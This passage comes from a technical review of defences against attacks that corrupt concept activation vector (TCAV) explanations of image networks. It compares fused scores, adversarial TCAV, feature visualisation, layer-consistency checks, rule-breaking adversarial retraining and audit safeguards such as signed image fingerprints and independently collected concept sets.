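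Even without an attack, fusing can make scores more consistent across layers but less accurate. In MobileNetV2, ordinary TCAV gave "honeycombed" an average score of 0.57 for the class "honeycomb" and "stratified", a layered texture, 0.47. After fusing, both scored 0.51. For zebras in the same network, zigzags scored slightly higher than stripes both before fusing (0.62 against 0.60) and after (0.63 against 0.60). But the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.10 to 0.03 for zigzags and from 0.15 to 0.02 for stripes, which made the doubtful ranking look much more certain.

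The method also adds settings that a dishonest analyst could exploit. With the default weights, "striped" scores 0.70 for zebras in GoogLeNet. Weighting the third stage's two terms equally raises this to 0.84, while putting more weight on similarity between layers in the second stage lowers it to 0.51. Anyone who relies on a fused score needs to know that the analyst fixed these weights before seeing the results.

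### Perturbing the examples to steady the vector

*Adversarial TCAV* is an earlier defence that borrows the attacker's method. Before recording activations, the researchers change every concept example and every random input by one step,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x h_k(x) ,$$

where $k$ is the class that the network already predicts for $x$. An attacker would usually move the pixels to change the prediction, whereas this step makes the network more confident in it. Since the concept examples and random inputs usually belong to different classes, the researchers expect the step to move the two groups of activations further apart. They then train ten linear classifiers with different random inputs and average the resulting vectors.

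A second version also removes any overlap between the two groups by subtracting from each comparison activation the part that lies along the concept activations (Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation). The classifier then learns from what remains.

The researchers tested how well the vectors could be used to retrieve images, but not whether they give correct importance scores. They ranked test images by conceptual sensitivity and measured the share of shark images recovered for the concept "fins" and of cat images for "tail". The table gives these shares in per cent, with standard deviations over 50 random seeds.

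| Network and concept | Ordinary CAV | Perturbed and averaged | With overlap removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18 ± 11 | 77 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 |
| VGG16, tail | 52 ± 21 | 81 ± 6 | 67 ± 13 |
| ResNet-18, fins | 44 ± 19 | 62 ± 6 | 67 ± 12 |
| ResNet-18, tail | 67 ± 15 | 77 ± 4 | 73 ± 7 |
| AlexNet, fins | 37 ± 22 | 65 ± 11 | 66 ± 8 |
| AlexNet, tail | 42 ± 15 | 60 ± 5 | 47 ± 11 |

A third concept, cat's fur, has identical results for VGG16 and AlexNet in the paper, presumably by mistake, so the table leaves it out.

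The vectors became better at finding images and varied less between seeds, but the perturbation may account for little of the reduced variation. In the VGG16 and ResNet-18 rows, the standard deviation of the perturbed and averaged version is smaller by a factor of 3.2 to 3.5, about what averaging ten independent vectors would give by itself ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). The match is only suggestive, because the recall of an averaged vector is not the average of ten recalls. A test of averaging without the perturbation would show how much the perturbation adds.

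The researchers also tested an attack on the images being searched. They altered test images until the network misclassified them and found that the images stayed closer to the new vectors than to ordinary CAVs. They did not alter the concept examples to mislead the method.

The perturbation would probably not undo a token-pushing attack. It strengthens whatever the network already detects in an image, so if an attacker has made the network detect honeycomb in images of corgis, the perturbation may well reinforce the error.

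Removing the overlap could also help against a different attack, in which someone supplies comparison images that are as stripy as the striped ones. In the worked example, that attack lowers the sign-count score of "striped" from 0.8 to 0. If the analyst first subtracts from the comparison mean $(4,-2)$ its component along the striped mean $(4,1)$, about $(0.71, -2.82)$ remains. The CAV then points along $(3.29, 3.82)$ and the score is 0.4, which recovers half of the loss, because the stripes in the two sets of images no longer cancel. This example uses only two numbers per image, and nobody seems to have tested the defence on a real network.

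### Looking at the vector

An analyst could try to spot a corrupted CAV by visualising it with DeepDream, which adjusts an image until its activations point in the CAV's direction. Kim and colleagues proposed using DeepDream to confirm that a CAV represents the intended concept.

Brown and Kvinge tested DeepDream against their own attack and concluded that it is not an effective defence. They altered the "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly" pictures with an untargeted attack prepared at layer mixed4d, then used DeepDream to generate images from the clean and corrupted CAVs at layers mixed3b and mixed4b. The images from the corrupted CAVs had unnatural colours but still resembled the original concept, so an analyst who looked for stripes would have found them.

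The experiment is described as small and relies on judging the images by eye. A targeted attack might be easier to spot, because an image generated from the "corgi" vector could show honeycomb. The strange colours might also alert someone who has a clean image for comparison. But an analyst who already has a trustworthy set of striped pictures has little reason to use the suspect ones.

Using faceted feature visualization to detect tampering would probably raise many false alarms, because plain noise changed its images almost as much as the attack did.

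### Comparing early and late layers

Another proposal is to train linear classifiers for a concept at several layers and flag any image on which the early and late ones disagree. It comes from the experiment in which an attack made an image model mistake a lemon for a tomato. As the attack progressed, the classifier at the last layer began to detect "sphere", the shape of a tomato, while the outputs of the "sphere" classifiers at the first and middle layers hardly changed.

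In one attacked image, the probability of a concept rose from 0.2 at the first layer to 0.8 at a later one, then dropped to 0 near the end. Natural images probably do not produce this pattern often, but the evidence is a few examples from preliminary work, which did not measure the rate of false alarms. False alarms seem likely for shapes, because the classifiers for "sphere" also worked better at later layers on unaltered images. The check can also miss attacks. When the attack turned a lemon into a banana, "yellow" stayed the same at every layer because both fruits are yellow.

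Nobody seems to have applied the check to concept examples. It needs an early layer that the attack has not affected, and a token-pushing attack may affect every early layer. The attack that Brown and Kvinge prepared at mixed4d also lowered the score of "striped" at mixed3a, a much earlier layer. If the classifiers at both layers now fail to detect the stripes, their outputs match and the check misses the attack.

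The check might catch altered stripes, for two reasons. First, importance scores differ from concept detections, so a classifier trained on clean stripes might still recognise the altered ones at mixed3a. Second, GoogLeNet has very early layers, before mixed3a, that can represent stripes, and a change of at most 8 steps per colour value may have little effect there. The check is unlikely to catch altered corgis, because those layers have no representation of a corgi to compare with.

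The classifiers need clean examples, so the check is most useful to someone with a small trusted set who wants to screen a large shared collection. An attacker who knew about the check could try to evade it by adding a penalty for changing the early activations.

### Retraining a network on broken rules

A different kind of defence changes the network. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed searching for small image changes that make a network violate a rule about concepts, such as

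$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign} .$$

The owner could then retrain the network on the altered images. The researchers evaluate the rule by attaching linear concept classifiers, much like those that produce CAVs, to the network's hidden layers. They combine the classifiers' outputs into one number using fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. "And" can be the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not $a$" is $1-a$.

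Suppose the network gives a photograph scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. The rule "not both red and octagonal, or a stop sign" then has a truth value of $\max(1-0.8,\, 0.95) = 0.95$. If a small change lowers the stop sign score to 0.1 but leaves the scores for red and octagonal unchanged, the truth value drops to 0.2. Projected gradient descent can search for a change that lowers the truth value.

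An ordinary attack could also remove the label by making the sign look less red to the network, but that would not break this rule. An attack that breaks the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" can keep the label while stopping the network from recognising the octagon. This resembles the attacks on concept bottleneck models that change the concepts but keep the class.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, tested the idea on handwritten digits and traffic signs. They retrained five kinds of network on equal numbers of clean and altered images. In a third test, they gave each class of traffic sign its own small coloured rectangle in the training images, so that a network could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. The table shows the F1 scores of three of the networks on signs without the rectangles, where 1 is a perfect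 score.

| Network | No retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking attack | Rule-supporting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The control retrains on images altered to make the rules hold better, and it works about as well as ordinary adversarial training. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from retraining on altered images of any kind. Altering the images to break the rules adds at most 0.02. For ResNet-8, this added gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

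Retraining on rule-breaking images also protected less against ordinary attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. On attacked traffic signs, the Vision Transformer scored 0 before any retraining, 0.69 after retraining on rule-breaking images, and 0.87 after ordinary adversarial training. The allowed change was $\varepsilon = 0.3$, or about 76 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with the 8 steps Brown and Kvinge allowed.

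Dankworth and colleagues also retrained a language model that detects security flaws in code, using rewritten programs that behave the same as the originals. Its F1 score rose from 0.569 to 0.587 with rule-breaking examples and fell to 0.423 with ordinary ones. The rise is less than half the standard deviation between runs, so the clearer result is that the rule-breaking examples avoided the drop seen with ordinary ones.

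These results all concern predictions and do not establish that explanations became more robust. Dankworth and colleagues also measure how often the networks satisfy the rules, but they warn that satisfying the rules does not show that a network uses the concepts. For example, a network that never detects an octagon cannot break a rule about octagonal signs.

Retraining may even harm the explanations. Dankworth and Schwalbe warned that it could ruin the attached concept classifiers, because the network's activations change while the classifiers stay the same. They suggested freezing the early layers or retraining the classifiers along with the network. In later experiments, Dankworth and colleagues kept the classifiers fixed and reported their quality after retraining "for transparency only", since it does not affect the predictions. However, that quality is essential for explaining the network.

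Adversarial training might still make a network more resistant to token pushing, because it can reduce how far a small pixel change moves the network's activations. An attacker would then have less room to move the concept examples. Testing this would require attacking the concept examples before and after retraining and comparing the TCAV scores. Even if the defence works, an outside auditor could not use it, because the auditor has to explain the network the company runs, not a retrained version.

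### Protecting the image sets

Careful handling of the images may protect against tampering better than any of these methods. Brown and Kvinge call for better security around the explanation process, but no one seems to have tested specific procedures against these attacks. The assessments below are inferred from how the attacks work, not from experiments.

| Procedure | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
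|---|---|---|
| Signed copies of the concept set | Changes to the pictures after signing | Pictures altered before signing, or chosen to mislead |
| A repeat test with independently collected examples | Altered or selectively chosen concept examples | A manipulated network |
| A published comparison set | Secret alteration or selection of comparison images | Altered concept examples, a manipulated network |

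Whoever collects the example pictures can compute a digital fingerprint of each file and sign the list of fingerprints. Changing one colour value by a single step gives a different fingerprint, so an analyst can detect changes that are invisible to the eye. This takes little effort and strongly protects a shared collection that many people download. It fails if the attacker alters the pictures before they are signed, which Brown and Kvinge's threat model allows. It also gives no protection when a company signs its own examples for an audit, because the signature only proves that the pictures came from the company. Resizing or recompressing the files changes the fingerprints too, so analysts should verify the originals before processing them.

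**Independent examples.** An auditor who collects new pictures of the concept from a different source doesn't need to know whether the company's pictures are genuine. The auditor needs more than one new set, because honestly collected sets can give very different concept activation vectors (CAVs).

Suppose the auditor collects $m$ sets, whose scores have mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$. If honest scores roughly follow a bell curve, the auditor can compare the company's score $T_0$ with them using

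$$t = \frac{T_0 - \bar{T}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/m}} .$$

If five sets give scores of 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, then $\bar{T} = 0.75$ and $s \approx 0.08$. A company score of 0.4 gives $t \approx -4.0$, well beyond the threshold of about 2.8 in absolute value for five sets at the 5% level. If the auditor's scores had the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, $t$ would be only −1.6, and the company could have obtained its score without tampering. The auditor can't estimate $s$ from a single new set.

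This procedure is the most useful of the three against a dishonest supplier, but also the most expensive. New pictures of stripes are easy to find, but new examples of a clinical sign may need several doctors to label them. The procedure gives little protection against an owner who has changed the network's gradients.

Publishing the comparison set lets other people repeat the calculation, look for an odd selection of images and substitute their own. This does not stop an attack by itself, since a carefully chosen set could still pass inspection. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the images at random from a large public collection that the company doesn't control, and to publish the list together with the rule for drawing them.

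If the company knows the comparison images before it hands over the concept examples, it can choose or alter the examples to get the score it wants against those images. The auditor should collect the concept examples first, then sample the comparison images, and publish both afterwards. If the auditor also made a signed fingerprint of the sampling rule at the start, the company could check that the auditor did not choose the images to get a particular result.
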